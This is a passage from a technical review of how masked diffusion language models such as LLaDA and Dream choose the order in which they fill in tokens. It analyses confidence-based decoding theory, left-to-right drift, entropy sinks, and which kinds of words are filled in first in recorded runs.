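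The theory concerns true uncertainty, though, while a decoder has only the model's own confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) gave the LLaDA base model 200 additions with long chains of carries. It failed on 8.5 percent of them when decoding in order of confidence and on none when decoding from right to left.

### The cost of committing tokens together

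Everything so far assumes one token per step. When the program draws both tokens independently in the same step, 48 percent of the pairs are not names of cities on the list (last column of the city table). Taking the most probable token at each blank gives "New City". The probabilities for each blank are already exact, so better training would not help.

The standard measure of this loss is the conditional total correlation. For a set $S$ of blanks, given the visible text $c$, it is

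$$\mathcal{C}(S\mid c)=\sum_{i\in S}H(x^i\mid c)-H(x^S\mid c)$$

The error from filling in several blanks at once is the sum of their separate uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty. For the two city blanks it is $0.97+1.56-1.56=0.97$ bits. Kang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the true distribution and the program's output is at least the sum of these errors over the groups of blanks that the program fills in together, averaged over texts. An exact model reaches this minimum. The smallest achievable error never rises with more steps, and it is zero when the program fills in one token per step.

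An average loss can hide how often the output makes no sense. Zhang and colleagues built blocks of eight bits in which one bit almost always had to match the parity of the others (whether they contained an odd or even number of ones). Drawing all eight at once broke this rule in about half of the blocks. Checking each group and redrawing the bad ones can remove such errors, but it takes at least $2^{\mathcal C}$ draws on average, with $\mathcal C$ in bits. This bound is about 2 for the city names and over 1,000 for a group with $\mathcal C$ of 10 bits.

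Filling in a group of tokens at once adds no error when the visible text already determines every token in the group. Copying a list therefore adds none, however long the list or unusual its items. Shuffling a list adds a lot of error because each item may appear only once, and this error grows without limit as the list gets longer, even when the model fills in only two tokens per step.

This also explains why models can safely commit formulaic tokens in groups. Zhong and colleagues found that the tokens LLaDA2.0 most often commits together are line breaks, punctuation, brackets in structured data and stock phrases. For example, a loop header in code fixes both the line break and the indentation that follow it, so neither depends on the other. They infer that the total correlation of such groups is near zero but do not measure it. By the same reasoning, a name that the model only has to copy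 from the prompt is as safe as a comma, even though the name carries meaning, because the context fixes both.

High confidence limits the error from filling in several tokens at once, because a group's total correlation can't exceed the sum of its tokens' entropies. But small uncertainties add up. Kang and colleagues consider the task of replacing one random item in a list of $n$. For a list of ten, an exact model gives each item a 90 percent probability of staying the same. A decoder that commits everything above 80 percent confidence then keeps all ten items, which is always wrong even though each choice is sensible by itself.

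### How many steps a decoder needs

Cai and Li (2026), in *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models*, turn the link between entropy and cost into a guarantee of speed. Their program goes through the blanks and adds up their entropies. Once the sum passes a threshold, it commits the blanks it has gone through and runs the network again. Easy stretches therefore take few steps and hard ones take many. To keep the KL divergence from the true distribution below $\varepsilon$, the expected number of steps is at most

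$$4\Big(\frac{H(X)}{\varepsilon}+1\Big)(\log_2L+1)+1$$

Every step except the last removes at least a threshold amount of uncertainty, so the number of steps depends mainly on the entropy of the text and only weakly on its length. The formula's constants are too large for it to be very useful at ordinary lengths. With 256 blanks and $\varepsilon=1$, it gives fewer than 256 steps only if the entropy is under about 6 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 440 equally likely texts.

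The proof assumes exact probabilities, and the program fills the blanks in random order. Entropy determines how many blanks it fills at each step, but not which ones it fills first. Despite the paper's title, the theorem therefore does not support filling in confident tokens first. Cai and Li leave sorted orders and imperfect models as open problems.

### What a confident token can reveal

These results give good reasons for a decoder to fill in easy tokens first, but they don't show whether the model has a plan. The "plan" in Kim and colleagues' title refers to the decoder's choice of positions. All of this work treats the model as a table of probabilities and ignores how the network computes them. A network that drafts the whole sentence internally and one that relies on local word patterns would fill the blanks in the same order if they assigned the same probabilities.

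In information theory, learning a token reduces uncertainty about the rest of the text, on average, by no more than the token's own entropy, so a nearly certain token settles almost nothing else. In the city example, filling the easier blank first with "New" leaves both York and Delhi possible, whereas filling the harder blank on the right would have fixed the whole name. If a confident early token does reflect a plan, the prompt and the visible text must already have determined that part of it. But a full stop that would fit almost any sentence can be just as certain, so a token's probability alone does not show whether it reflects a plan.

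## Which positions are filled first in recorded runs

With low-confidence remasking, models mostly fill the canvas from left to right, with many small departures from that order and a few large ones. Gong and colleagues measured this for LLaDA, Dream and DiffuCoder on a canvas of 512 positions, with the models committing one token per step. They used GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python functions to complete, for code. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples, and the HumanEval prompts included none. LLaDA ran at temperature 0 and the other two at 0.2.

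The paper plots AR-ness as curves without printing values, so the scales of the plots give only a rough idea of the scores. LLaDA's local and global curves fit on a scale marked up to 0.6. The scales for Dream and DiffuCoder go up to 1, and the one for the instruction-tuned DiffuCoder starts at about 0.7. A random order would score close to 0. Gong and colleagues attribute the higher scores of Dream and DiffuCoder to the fact that both started as autoregressive models. LLaDA never had such training and still scores far above chance, so a model can tend to fill in text from left to right without having started as an autoregressive model.

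Code had a lower and more variable global AR-ness than mathematics. The models more often filled later tokens first and left some early blanks open until near the end. Gong and colleagues compare this to a programmer jumping back and forth through a file. The comparison between code and mathematics supports this only weakly, because the mathematics curve for adapted models comes from Dream and the code curve from DiffuCoder. Only LLaDA was tested on both, and with different prompts. HumanEval solutions are also short, so they leave much of a 512-token canvas over, and the order in which the model fills the remaining space also affects the measured AR-ness.

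### The entropy sink

At the first step, the prompt is the only visible text. Gong and colleagues plotted the model's confidence at each position for this step and got an L-shaped curve. Confidence was very high for the blanks right after the prompt, then dropped steeply and stayed flat over a long stretch. They call this pattern the entropy sink.

The sink makes decoding move right one token at a time. The program commits the blank beside the prompt because its score is highest. The next blank then has a visible left neighbour, which raises its confidence. Occasionally a token far to the right scores higher and the program commits it early. The blank after it then also has a visible left neighbour, so the program can start filling rightward from there too. If it alternates between the two places in long stretches, local AR-ness stays high, but global AR-ness@1 falls because every step at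 the second place skips the leftmost blank.

Gong and colleagues suggest that blanks near the prompt receive stronger positional signals and have closer context. They also see a possible link to the attention sink, the tendency of transformers to direct much of their attention to the first tokens of a text, but they leave the cause open. Part of the effect needs no special mechanism. Even a model with exact probabilities would be unsure about position 80 of an empty canvas, since one extra word anywhere before it shifts everything that follows. The first position has no such problem. An L-shaped curve is therefore what one would expect from any good model of text, and the open question is how much steeper the real curve is. (A later passage in the paper places the high-entropy tokens on the left, which contradicts its own description of the curve and looks like a slip.)

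### Higher temperatures loosen the order

On HumanEval, both the base and the instruction-tuned DiffuCoder had much lower AR-ness at temperature 1.0 than at 0.2. Gong and colleagues also show one run at 1.2 in which the model first fills in much of the right-hand side, including the padding that sets the answer's length, and writes the key parts of the code near the end of the run.

DiffuCoder, like Dream, ranks blanks by entropy, which does not depend on which token the program draws. Temperature can still change the order in two ways. It can change which tokens the program draws, and those tokens become context for later steps. It can also change the ranking itself if the program computes entropy after applying the temperature. For example, suppose one blank has two candidates with probability 0.5 each, and another has one candidate at 0.9 and a hundred others at 0.001 each. The first blank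 has lower entropy at temperature 1, but the second has lower entropy at temperature 0.5.

| Temperature | Entropy, two equal candidates | Entropy, one favourite and a long tail | Filled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | about 0 | the favourite |
| 1.2 | 0.69 | 1.75 | the equal pair |

A low temperature nearly removes the long tail of unlikely tokens, while a high one gives it more weight. An even split between two tokens stays the same at any temperature. The order recorded at a temperature of 0.2 therefore depends partly on that setting.

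At temperature 1.0, where the order was looser, the base model solved 55.2 percent of the problems in one attempt, down from 67.1 percent at 0.2. With ten attempts at 1.0, it solved 87.8 percent at least once. Gong and colleagues attribute the gain from repeated attempts to variety in both the tokens and their order. Because temperature changes both, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

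### Nearby shuffles and distant jumps

Xue and colleagues printed the most complete set of values. They ran nine base models on all 164 HumanEval problems, once with a free canvas and once with blocks of 16. In both settings the canvas was 256 tokens, and the models always took the most probable token and committed one per step. The first score is the share of adjacent token pairs that the model filled from left to right, and the second is the same share for all pairs. A random order gives 0.5 on both.

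Filling in text in blocks of 16 raises the score for all pairs to 0.971 even if the order inside each block is random. The last column of the table removes this effect. Its values can be calculated from the printed scores because every out-of-order pair in such a run must lie within a single block, and they are accurate to about 0.01.

| Model | Adjacent pairs, free canvas | All pairs, free canvas | All pairs, blocks of 16 | Pairs inside a block |
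|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.631 | 0.932 | 0.990 | 0.83 |
| Dream-7B | 0.638 | 0.884 | 0.992 | 0.86 |
| Dream-Coder-7B | 0.652 | 0.937 | 0.991 | 0.85 |
| CoDA | 0.583 | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.78 |
| dQwen3-1.7B | 0.657 | 0.974 | 0.992 | 0.86 |
| dQwen3.5-2B | 0.646 | 0.971 | 0.991 | 0.85 |
| dQwen3.5-9B | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 0.85 |

Dream-Coder is a version of Dream for programming, and CoDA is a small code model adapted from the autoregressive Qwen3-1.7B. The table leaves out the dQwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, which score almost the same as the two it includes.

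Xue and colleagues conclude that the models decode from left to right globally but flexibly at close range. The models must also make some long jumps, because shuffling at close range alone would not produce these numbers. A program that filled the canvas in consecutive groups of four, picking at random inside each group, would score 0.62 on adjacent pairs, much like the real models, but 0.994 on all pairs. It would put about 190 of the 32,640 pairs out of order, compared with about 2,200 for LLaDA and 3,800 for Dream. A token filled a hundred places too early puts about a hundred pairs out of order, so about twenty such tokens per answer would account for the difference between LLaDA and this program.

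One idea in the paper would fit this. Xue and colleagues suggest that most words depend mainly on what comes before them, apart from a small set $A$ of "anchor" tokens, such as a later noun that settles the meaning of an earlier phrase:

$$q(x)=q(x_A)\prod_{i\notin A}q(x_i\mid x_{<i},x_A)$$

A decoder that filled the anchors first and the rest from left to right would make a few long jumps. The paper offers this idea to explain why a network with mostly left-to-right layers can work as a diffusion model, but it does not check which tokens jump ahead. Filling padding or line breaks early would also raise the count of misplaced pairs.

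The scores are also a poor measure of the order within a solution, because they cover pairs of positions across the whole canvas. If a solution takes up 60 of the 256 positions, only about 5 percent of all pairs lie inside it. A model could fill those 60 in random order, then the rest strictly from left to right, and still score 0.973.

With a free canvas, Dream has the lowest score for all pairs, below LLaDA, although Li and colleagues found it much closer to left-to-right order on global AR-ness@1 (0.92 against 0.73). The results probably differ because an early token far to the right counts as only one out-of-order step on AR-ness@1 but can put hundreds of pairs out of order. When blocks rule out long jumps, Dream scores slightly higher than LLaDA on pairs too. Dream seems to work outward from the left more steadily than LLaDA, with rarer but longer exceptions.

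The pairwise scores also cast doubt on Li and colleagues' claim that fast decoders such as Fast-dLLM, a threshold method, gain speed by reinforcing left-to-right decoding. They report that Fast-dLLM raises LLaDA's AR-ness from 0.73 to 0.87 and Dream's from 0.92 to 0.94. When Xue and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA needed only 83 steps on average for 256 tokens. Its score for all pairs rose from 0.932 to 0.945, and its score for adjacent pairs stayed at 0.63. The two studies used different settings, but much of LLaDA's increase in AR-ness may come from how Li and colleagues ordered tokens committed together, which the pairwise scores ignore.

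### Order inside blocks

In block decoding, each block starts under the same conditions as the first step, with all the text to its left in place and the block itself blank, so the entropy sink can form again at the block's left edge. The effect should be stronger in models trained to write in blocks, such as LLaDA2.0, because they predict each block from the earlier ones, with no text to its right.

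The block runs of Xue and colleagues fit this account. Within blocks of 16 positions, LLaDA filled the left position first in about 83 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for a random order. For adjacent pairs across the whole canvas, the figure was lower, at 68 percent, so LLaDA often skips a blank and returns to it.

Zhong and colleagues tested a much larger model, the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2-flash, on 58 benchmarks. They computed Kendall's τ within blocks, so the order of the blocks does not inflate it. In mathematics, reasoning and code, τ was above 0.8, while the table above implies a τ of about 0.66 inside LLaDA's blocks of 16 on HumanEval. The true gap is probably larger, because LLaDA2-flash commits several tokens at once and these ties lower τ. LLaDA2-flash was first trained as an autoregressive model and then trained to write in short blocks, and either could explain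 its stricter order.

τ was lower for agentic tasks, such as calling software tools, and for language understanding. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to these tasks favouring gathering meaning globally over deriving it line by line. Answer length is another possible reason, because they found that τ drops in the final block in every domain, which they trace to end-of-sequence tokens. An answer of one or two blocks consists largely of its final block, so short answers would have a low average τ whatever the task. They did group answers by number of blocks, and found that τ followed similar curves through the text within each domain. It stayed high throughout for reasoning tasks, while for code it was lower near the beginning and end than in the middle.

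Answers that got stuck repeating themselves had a τ near 0, at least partly because of ties. Even in orderly answers, τ falls sharply at some points, as in one where the model has to work out where a football player ends up after three players swap positions. In such answers, the lowest values tend to come at paragraph breaks or where the reasoning gives way to the final answer. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model places markers there to plan the layout of the next passage. But the same dips would appear if line breaks and stock phrases were just easy to predict and the model filled them in together.

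### Where the drift comes from in training

The masked objective treats all orders alike, so the left-to-right drift must have another cause. Xue and colleagues tested whether it comes from the architecture of dQwen3.5, in which three quarters of the layers process text only from left to right. They trained a comparison model, dQwen3-1.7B, with the same recipe but with attention in both directions in every layer. It scored 0.657 on adjacent pairs and 0.974 on all pairs, compared with 0.646 and 0.971 for the dQwen3.5 model of similar size, so the one-way layers do not make the order more left-to-right.

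Starting from an autoregressive model does not determine the order either. CoDA and dQwen3-1.7B both started from the autoregressive model Qwen3-1.7B, yet CoDA has the lowest score for adjacent pairs of all nine models and dQwen3-1.7B has the highest. Their later training, which differed in both data and method, must account for the difference.

Li and colleagues blame the training data. To measure how sequential a dataset is, they split each answer to a prompt $x$ into segments $s_1,\dots,s_N$ and ask an autoregressive model how much the earlier segments help to predict each later one:

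$$\text{SeqDep}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\big[\log p(s_n\mid x,s_{<n})-\log p(s_n\mid x)\big]$$

A score near 0 would mean the segments could be written independently. FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and OpenR1-Math, a set of long worked solutions, both had high scores. In OpenR1-Math, the dependence between segments grew as the solutions went on.

This shows that the parts of a text depend on one another, but not that the dependence runs from left to right. By the chain rule, the sum in the formula equals

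$$\log p(s_1,\dots,s_N\mid x)-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(s_n\mid x)$$

and this does not change if the segments come in a different order. With exact probabilities, a text and the same text with its paragraphs reversed would get the same SeqDep. Better evidence about direction comes from the result of Kim and colleagues that a masked model predicts ordinary text slightly better from left to right than in random orders, though that does not separate the data from the network.

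Li and colleagues also trained both models further on long worked solutions. Afterward, LLaDA's global AR-ness@1 rose from 0.73 to 0.81, while Dream's, which had little room to rise, went from 0.92 to 0.93. LLaDA's larger increase fits their explanation, but longer solutions also leave less padding on the canvas, which could raise the score without changing how the model writes sentences.

They then tried the reverse, training on about 103,000 examples that each contain several independent solutions to one problem, followed by a summary. Plots of the resulting runs show several solutions growing side by side, but the decoder forced this by giving every solution a share of the tokens committed at each step. The paper does not report AR-ness for these models when they choose the order freely, so it is unclear whether the new data alone would have weakened the drift.

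Gong and colleagues tracked AR-ness through DiffuCoder's training and found that it can move in either direction.

| Training stage | Less training | More training | AR-ness | HumanEval, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to diffusion | 65 billion tokens | 700 billion tokens | rises | 39.0 to 31.1 |
| Training on selected code | 16 billion tokens | 65 billion tokens, with repeats | falls | 66.5 to 67.1 |
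| Instruction tuning | 1 pass over the data | 5 passes | falls | 67.1 to 72.0 |

They suspect that low-quality data explains the first row. In the other two stages, the model had a strong left-to-right bias after its first pass over good data, and the bias weakened with repetition while the scores improved. They think the model learns left-to-right dependencies first and others later. With only two checkpoints per stage, this is only a reasonable guess. But the results do rule out the idea that every additional pass over sequential text makes the order more sequential.

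A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded code that passed its tests, lowered global AR-ness again. Training may account for only part of this drop, because Gong and colleagues measured it at a higher temperature, which by itself makes the order less left-to-right. They used the higher setting because the trained model worked best at 0.3 or 0.4 instead of 0.2.

### The U-shaped pattern

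*PC-Sampler* (Huang et al., 2025) reports a different order. When LLaDA solved GSM8K problems on a canvas of 256 positions, it filled both ends first and the middle last, which appears as a U in a heatmap of position against step.

This can't be the same behaviour that Xue and colleagues recorded, even though both canvases have 256 positions. Filling a program inward from both ends at equal speed would put half of all pairs out of order, giving a pairwise score of 0.5 and a τ of 0. LLaDA scored 0.932 on HumanEval, which allows only about nine positions at the right-hand end to be filled before everything else. Dream's score allows about fifteen. Since LLaDA's score is an average over 164 problems, it would also allow a full U in about one run in seven if all the others were strictly left to right.

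Padding most likely explains the difference. Xue and colleagues tested base models, and only LLaDA's instruct version learned to fill the end of the canvas with EOS. That version should produce a U-shaped pattern, because the entropy sink leads to early filling on the left and padding leads to early filling on the right. The task and prompts also differ, so a clean test would run both versions of LLaDA on the same problems.

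Decoding in blocks can also prevent the right arm of the U from appearing. With blocks of 32 on a canvas of 256 positions, the program can't fill any of the last 32 until it has filled the first 224. EOS tokens can then be filled before other positions only within their own block, and the drop in τ that Zhong and colleagues found in the final block looks like a smaller version of the right arm.

The remaining difference comes from whether EOS tokens are counted. Suppose the program writes a 100-token answer on a 256-token canvas strictly from left to right and fills the other 156 positions with EOS from the right-hand end inward, alternating between the two until the answer is complete. τ is then about −0.04 over the whole canvas, which looks like a random order, but 1 over the answer alone. The U and the left-to-right drift are therefore compatible as descriptions of the answer's words,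 and they disagree about the unused part of the canvas.

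## Which kinds of words are filled first in recorded runs

Three studies have sorted the tokens in recorded runs by kind, and their results seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues had LLaDA and Dream turn small graphs of facts into sentences. Both models filled in names first, and LLaDA filled in punctuation last. Zhong and colleagues report that LLaDA2-flash fills in numbers, proper nouns, conjunctions and punctuation early, and adjectives, adverbs and adpositions (mostly prepositions) late. They conclude that the model builds a "structural backbone" first and then adds the details. *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard rule favours trivial tokens such as line breaks, full stops and "the".

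The three studies differ on whether content, structure or filler is filled first. But the teams define these classes differently, and much of the conflict disappears once the definitions match.

### How the studies classify tokens

Each example in WebNLG, Wang and colleagues' main test set, contains one to seven facts. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Bedford Aerodrome, cityServed, Bedford Autodrome). The prompt lists the triples and asks for a single sentence that covers them. After decoding, a program searches the sentence for the names in the triples and labels every match as an entity. It then looks for words from the relation names. A grammatical tagger sorts the remaining tokens, adding other proper nouns and numerals to the entities, counting verbs as relations, and separating out stop words and punctuation. Because names take priority, the "of" in "Bank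 of England" counts as part of an entity if the prompt contains that name. EOS tokens are not assigned to any class, and the models fill in one token per step.

Zhong and colleagues ran a part-of-speech tagger on LLaDA2-flash's answers to knowledge benchmarks, which are mostly exam and trivia questions. They sorted about 69 million words into 17 parts of speech and averaged the "local step" within a block for each part of speech. These categories don't depend on the prompt, so a name counts as a proper noun whether the model copied it from the prompt or recalled it.

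Huang and colleagues use a fixed list of frequent tokens that carry little meaning: punctuation, layout symbols and a few function words. They leave EOS off the list because LLaDA uses it as padding. They measure what share of the committed tokens is on the list and compare it with the share in text from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an autoregressive model.

### Names lead in both rankings

The parts of speech can be regrouped to match the WebNLG classes. Proper nouns and numerals correspond to entities. Determiners, adpositions, auxiliaries, pronouns, conjunctions and particles correspond to stop words. Verbs make up most of the relation class. The last column of the table weights each part of speech by its printed count. The other columns use the scale from 0 (first step) to 1 (last step).

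| Class | LLaMA 3.3, left to right | LLaDA | Dream | LLaDA2-flash, step in block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | 0.474 | 0.385 | 0.423 | 3.42 |
| Function words | 0.501 | 0.576 | 0.613 | 5.12 |
| Verbs and relation words | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.655 | 5.60 |
| Punctuation | 0.609 | 0.631 | 0.616 | 4.56 |

All three diffusion models commit names and numbers first, then function words, then verbs, while the place of punctuation varies between models. The autoregressive LLaMA shows the same order for these three classes because names tend to come slightly earlier in these sentences, but its gaps are much smaller. Function words trail names by 0.027 in LLaMA, 0.191 in LLaDA and 0.190 in Dream. Position in the sentence therefore explains only a small part of the lead names have in the diffusion models.

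Entities also lead outside WebNLG. On LAGRANGE, a set that pairs Wikipedia sentences with facts from a database, LLaDA's entities average 0.427. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but two models with different training agree, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

They call this order "content-first", which is too broad, because verbs and relation words also carry content and come after function words in both models. Names and numbers come first. In LLaDA2-flash, common nouns average 4.80, close to the average of 4.60 for all words, and adjectives come last at 6.29. A study that grouped names, verbs and adjectives together as content words would average one very early group with two late ones, and might find no pattern.

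The original caption describes the last column as positions in the block, but it probably shows decoding steps. In a full block of 32 tokens, the smallest size tested for this model, positions average 16.5. Even if the tagger merged those tokens into 24 words, the average would be 12.5. An average of 4.60 fits decoding steps if the model finishes a block in about eight steps, committing four tokens at a time. The column could show positions only if most blocks held just a few words.

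### Why punctuation moves

On WebNLG, LLaDA's figure for punctuation is 0.631, only slightly higher than the figure for LLaMA, which writes from left to right. Each answer is supposed to be one sentence ending in a full stop, so LLaDA's high figure may reflect the position of the full stop rather than a tendency to fill in structure last.

Punctuation comes closer behind function words in the diffusion models than its position in the text would predict. It trails them by 0.108 in LLaMA, 0.055 in LLaDA and 0.003 in Dream. The gap shrinks partly because names move to the front, leaving all the other classes to share the later part of the scale. That could account for much of the change in LLaDA, but hardly for the near-zero gap in Dream. Training also matters, since LLaDA commits its first full stop much earlier after fine-tuning on WebNLG.

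LLaDA2-flash writes longer answers and divides them into blocks of about 32 tokens, regardless of where sentences begin or end. A full stop can fall anywhere in a block, so its position no longer causes it to be filled late. Punctuation averages 4.56, almost exactly the average for all words, so its rank of seventh among 17 parts of speech does not mean it is filled early.

This gives little support to the idea that the models fill in a sentence's structural words first. Conjunctions such as "and" are also close to average (4.54), while other words that hold a sentence together come later than average, including auxiliaries (4.79), determiners (5.26) and adpositions (6.07). Interjections, numbers, proper nouns, symbols and a leftover class for words the tagger could not place are clearly early. Some of the leftover words may be fragments. If the tagger read each block separately, a word split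 by a block boundary would leave a meaningless piece at the left edge of the next block, where decoding tends to start.

There is better evidence that details are filled late. LLaDA2-flash fills adjectives 1.5 steps later than nouns on average, even though an adjective usually stands before its noun and would be filled first in a left-to-right order. Zhong and colleagues say that verbs are filled in the middle, with the nouns, and adverbs near the end, but their table has verbs at 5.60 and adverbs at 5.44, which places adverbs slightly earlier.

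### Fast and slow blocks

These averages have another weakness, which the WebNLG figures don't share. LLaDA2-flash commits as many tokens per step as its confidence allows, so some blocks take far fewer steps than others. The local step isn't rescaled for this, so a word in a block that takes few steps gets a low number even if the model fills it last.

Suppose one block restates some numbers and takes 4 steps to fill, while another contains prose and takes 12. If the model fills both in random order at an even pace, the average token is filled at step 2.5 in the numerical block and step 6.5 in the prose block. Numbers would then seem to be filled four steps earlier than adjectives, even though the order within each block is random. The actual difference between numbers and adjectives is three steps.

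The paper's case studies make this explanation plausible. Zhong and colleagues found that the model commits the most tokens at once when it repeats numbers, restates a logical step or follows a template. In programming tasks, it fills in the standard opening lines quickly and slows down at the core of the program. Numbers and symbols are common in the passages the model fills quickly, and adjectives are probably more common in those it fills slowly.

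They also argue that the ranking does not simply follow frequency, since common classes such as nouns and punctuation are not filled earliest. That is true, but it does not correct for the difference in speed between blocks. One could do that by dividing each step number by the number of steps its block took, or by comparing pairs of words within the same block. Until someone does, the early place of proper nouns in LLaDA2-flash is weaker evidence than the early place of entities on WebNLG, where every step commits one token and the scale is the same for every answer.

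### Trivial tokens and base rates

Huang and colleagues tried a longer and a shorter list of trivial tokens to check whether their result depends on the list. The table gives the average share of trivial tokens under each list.

| Tokens that count as trivial | Diffusion model | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|
| The original list | 41.7% | 20.9% |
| The list plus common stop words | 49.0% | 33.7% |
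| Spaces and line breaks only | 8.9% | 7.2% |

The diffusion model has the higher share each time. Under the original list its share is twice the autoregressive model's, but for spaces and line breaks it is only 1.7 points higher. Adding the stop words raises the autoregressive share by 12.8 points and the diffusion share by 7.3, so the diffusion model uses fewer of the added words. Its higher share must come mainly from punctuation and the few function words on the original list.

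These shares measure how much of the text is trivial, not when the model commits it. Under the standard rule, the program commits every position exactly once, so if 40 of an answer's 100 tokens are trivial, 40 percent of its commitments are trivial in any order. If the model tended to commit trivial tokens early, their share would be high in the first steps and low near the end. Huang and colleagues plot the share at each step and describe it as staying near 40 percent throughout. Their finding that LLaDA's text contains more trivial tokens is compatible with names coming first.

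Huang and colleagues suggest that the decoding rule picks trivial tokens because they are easy to predict. This could increase their number as well as cause them to be filled earlier. At a blank far from any visible text, many sentences are possible, and a comma or "the" fits more of them than any particular noun does. If the program commits such a token there, the rest of the sentence has to fit around it.

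The comparison with Qwen can't confirm this, because the two models differ in training, style and vocabulary. A vocabulary that stores a full stop and a line break as one token, for instance, gives a lower count than one that stores them separately. A better baseline would be the same diffusion model writing strictly from left to right.

One of their recorded runs shows how committing a comma early can cause an error. The problem asks for the yearly salary of someone who teaches 35 hours a week at $20 an hour, which comes to $700 a week. At step 121, the model proposed the digit 7 for position 75 with a confidence of 0.63 and a comma for position 76 with a confidence of 0.79, and the program committed the comma. As a thousands separator, the comma ruled out 700, and the model wrote $3,050 instead.

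The comma is on the list of trivial tokens, but here it determined how large the number had to be. Whether a token is trivial depends on its position, which no fixed list can capture. The comma was also filled almost halfway through decoding, at step 121 of 256, rather than at the start. Huang and colleagues then found that suppressing trivial tokens improved accuracy, but this intervention doesn't show what the model does on its own.

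### Tokens that the model commits together

Zhong and colleagues used word clouds of the most frequent token groups on all 58 benchmarks to identify the formulaic groups that LLaDA2-flash commits in one step, such as punctuation with line breaks. They conclude that the model fills in text in parallel mainly where the text adds little meaning.

The word clouds show the most frequent groups, which favours formulaic text. A full stop followed by a line break occurs in almost every answer, while any particular name occurs in only a few. Even if the model committed whole names in one step as readily as it commits a full stop and a line break, the names would be spread over thousands of different groups, and none would be frequent enough to appear in the clouds. The clouds therefore don't show which kinds of token the model prefers to commit together. That would require comparing how often the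 pieces of a name share a step with how often neighbouring punctuation marks do.

### Function words first in older models

The question of which words should come first is older than today's diffusion models. Ford, Duckworth and colleagues (2018), in *The Importance of Generation Order in Language Modeling*, split the vocabulary in two and trained a model to write each sentence in two passes. The first pass produces a template $y^{(1)}$, with the words from one half in place and gaps for the rest. The second pass fills the gaps with the remaining words $y^{(2)}$. Each sentence has exactly one template, so its probability is simply

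$$p(y)=p_1(y^{(1)})\,p_2(y^{(2)}\mid y^{(1)})$$

For one news sentence about a football match, the function-word template keeps little more than "'s", "is a", "against the", "at" and "on". The content-word template keeps words such as "scotland", "next game", "friendly" and "czech republic".

The team compared the splits by perplexity, where a lower score is better. Perplexity expresses the model's average uncertainty as the number of equally likely words it would be choosing between.

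| Words in the first pass | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Function words | 40.1 |
| The 78 or so most common words | 40.9 |
| All words, ordinary left-to-right model | 41.7 |
| Content words | 42.4 |
| Rare words | 43.1 |
| An arbitrary half of the vocabulary | 45.2 |

A model with exact probabilities would get the same perplexity from every split, so the differences show which order is easier to learn. The two-pass model that produced function words first did best of its kind, but a left-to-right model enlarged to the same number of parameters did slightly better, with a perplexity of 39.7. Ford and colleagues imposed these orders, so the experiment does not show which order a model would follow if none were imposed.

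They offer two explanations for the result. It may be easier to settle a sentence's grammar before its content. Or it may help to put off rare words, because once one is placed, every later prediction has to build on a context that was uncommon in training. Function words and the most common words are nearly the same set, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either one could also explain why a diffusion model fills in a full stop early.

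A year later, in *Sequence Modeling with Unconstrained Generation Order*, Emelianenko, Voita and Serdyukov (2019) trained a network that starts from an empty text and inserts one token at a time, at a position it selects. Training favours the orders in which the network assigns the highest probability to the correct insertions. This network also started with easy tokens. When it translated from Russian to English, it tended to insert punctuation and conjunctions early, nouns, adjectives, prepositions and adverbs in the middle, and verbs and particles last. It also tended to produce paired quotation marks and brackets together.

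Verbs come late in the insertion model, as they do in LLaDA, Dream and LLaDA2-flash. But there is good reason to expect punctuation to come later in LLaDA than in an insertion model, even if both start with the easiest tokens. An insertion model can place a full stop early and still add any number of words before it. A masked diffusion model has to put the full stop at a particular position on the canvas, which fixes how many tokens come before it. It may give a high probability to the sentence having a full stop, but spread that probability over many positions.

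### Names that the model can copy

On WebNLG, the model fills in names early, possibly because the prompt contains them. It can copy "Bedford Aerodrome" exactly, but it has to find its own wording for a relation such as "cityServed". It could write that the aerodrome serves the city, or that the city has an aerodrome. The names will appear in the answer either way, but the verb depends on how the model phrases the sentence.

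Copying would also reconcile this result with that of Ford and colleagues. Their model writes news sentences from scratch, so it has to guess every name. A name that occurs once in 100,000 words carries about 17 bits of information when the model has to guess it, but almost none when the prompt supplies it and the context shows that it comes next. A rule that starts with the easy tokens would therefore fill names among the last in Ford and colleagues' task and among the first when the model can copy them from the prompt.

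The insertion model provides some evidence for this. Emelianenko and colleagues also trained it to write captions for photographs, and conjunctions no longer came early. They explain that a translator can take "and" from the source sentence, while a caption writer needs it only if the caption mentions two things. Adjectives and adverbs moved to the end, since a picture does not determine which of its features the caption will describe. The translation and captioning versions differed in their training data as well as their type of input, so the change in order supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

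The length of names may add to the effect. Most vocabularies split an unusual name or a number such as 83.2104 into several tokens. Once the first tokens are in place, the others are nearly certain, and the program commits them soon afterwards. A class average counts every token separately, so one early decision about a name can add four or five early tokens to the average. Function words are usually single tokens, so this doesn't happen with them.

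Recorded runs provide fairly solid evidence that names are filled in early, but they can't establish why. This order would appear if the model first determines what the sentence is about, but also if it copies whichever words it gives the highest probability.

Changing the prompt would help to separate the explanations. An experiment could use prompts that describe a person or place without naming it, so that the model has to recall the name, and check whether the name is still filled in early. The existing WebNLG runs could provide a first test. Wang and colleagues report one average for all names, but the classification rules distinguish names that match the prompt from names that only the tagger recognises, so the two groups could be compared.

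## Why end-of-sequence tokens are filled in so early

Early end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens are the best-explained part of the order in which these models fill in text. Researchers have observed the pattern, traced it to the padding used in instruction tuning, and eliminated it by changing that padding.

### Longer canvases, shorter answers

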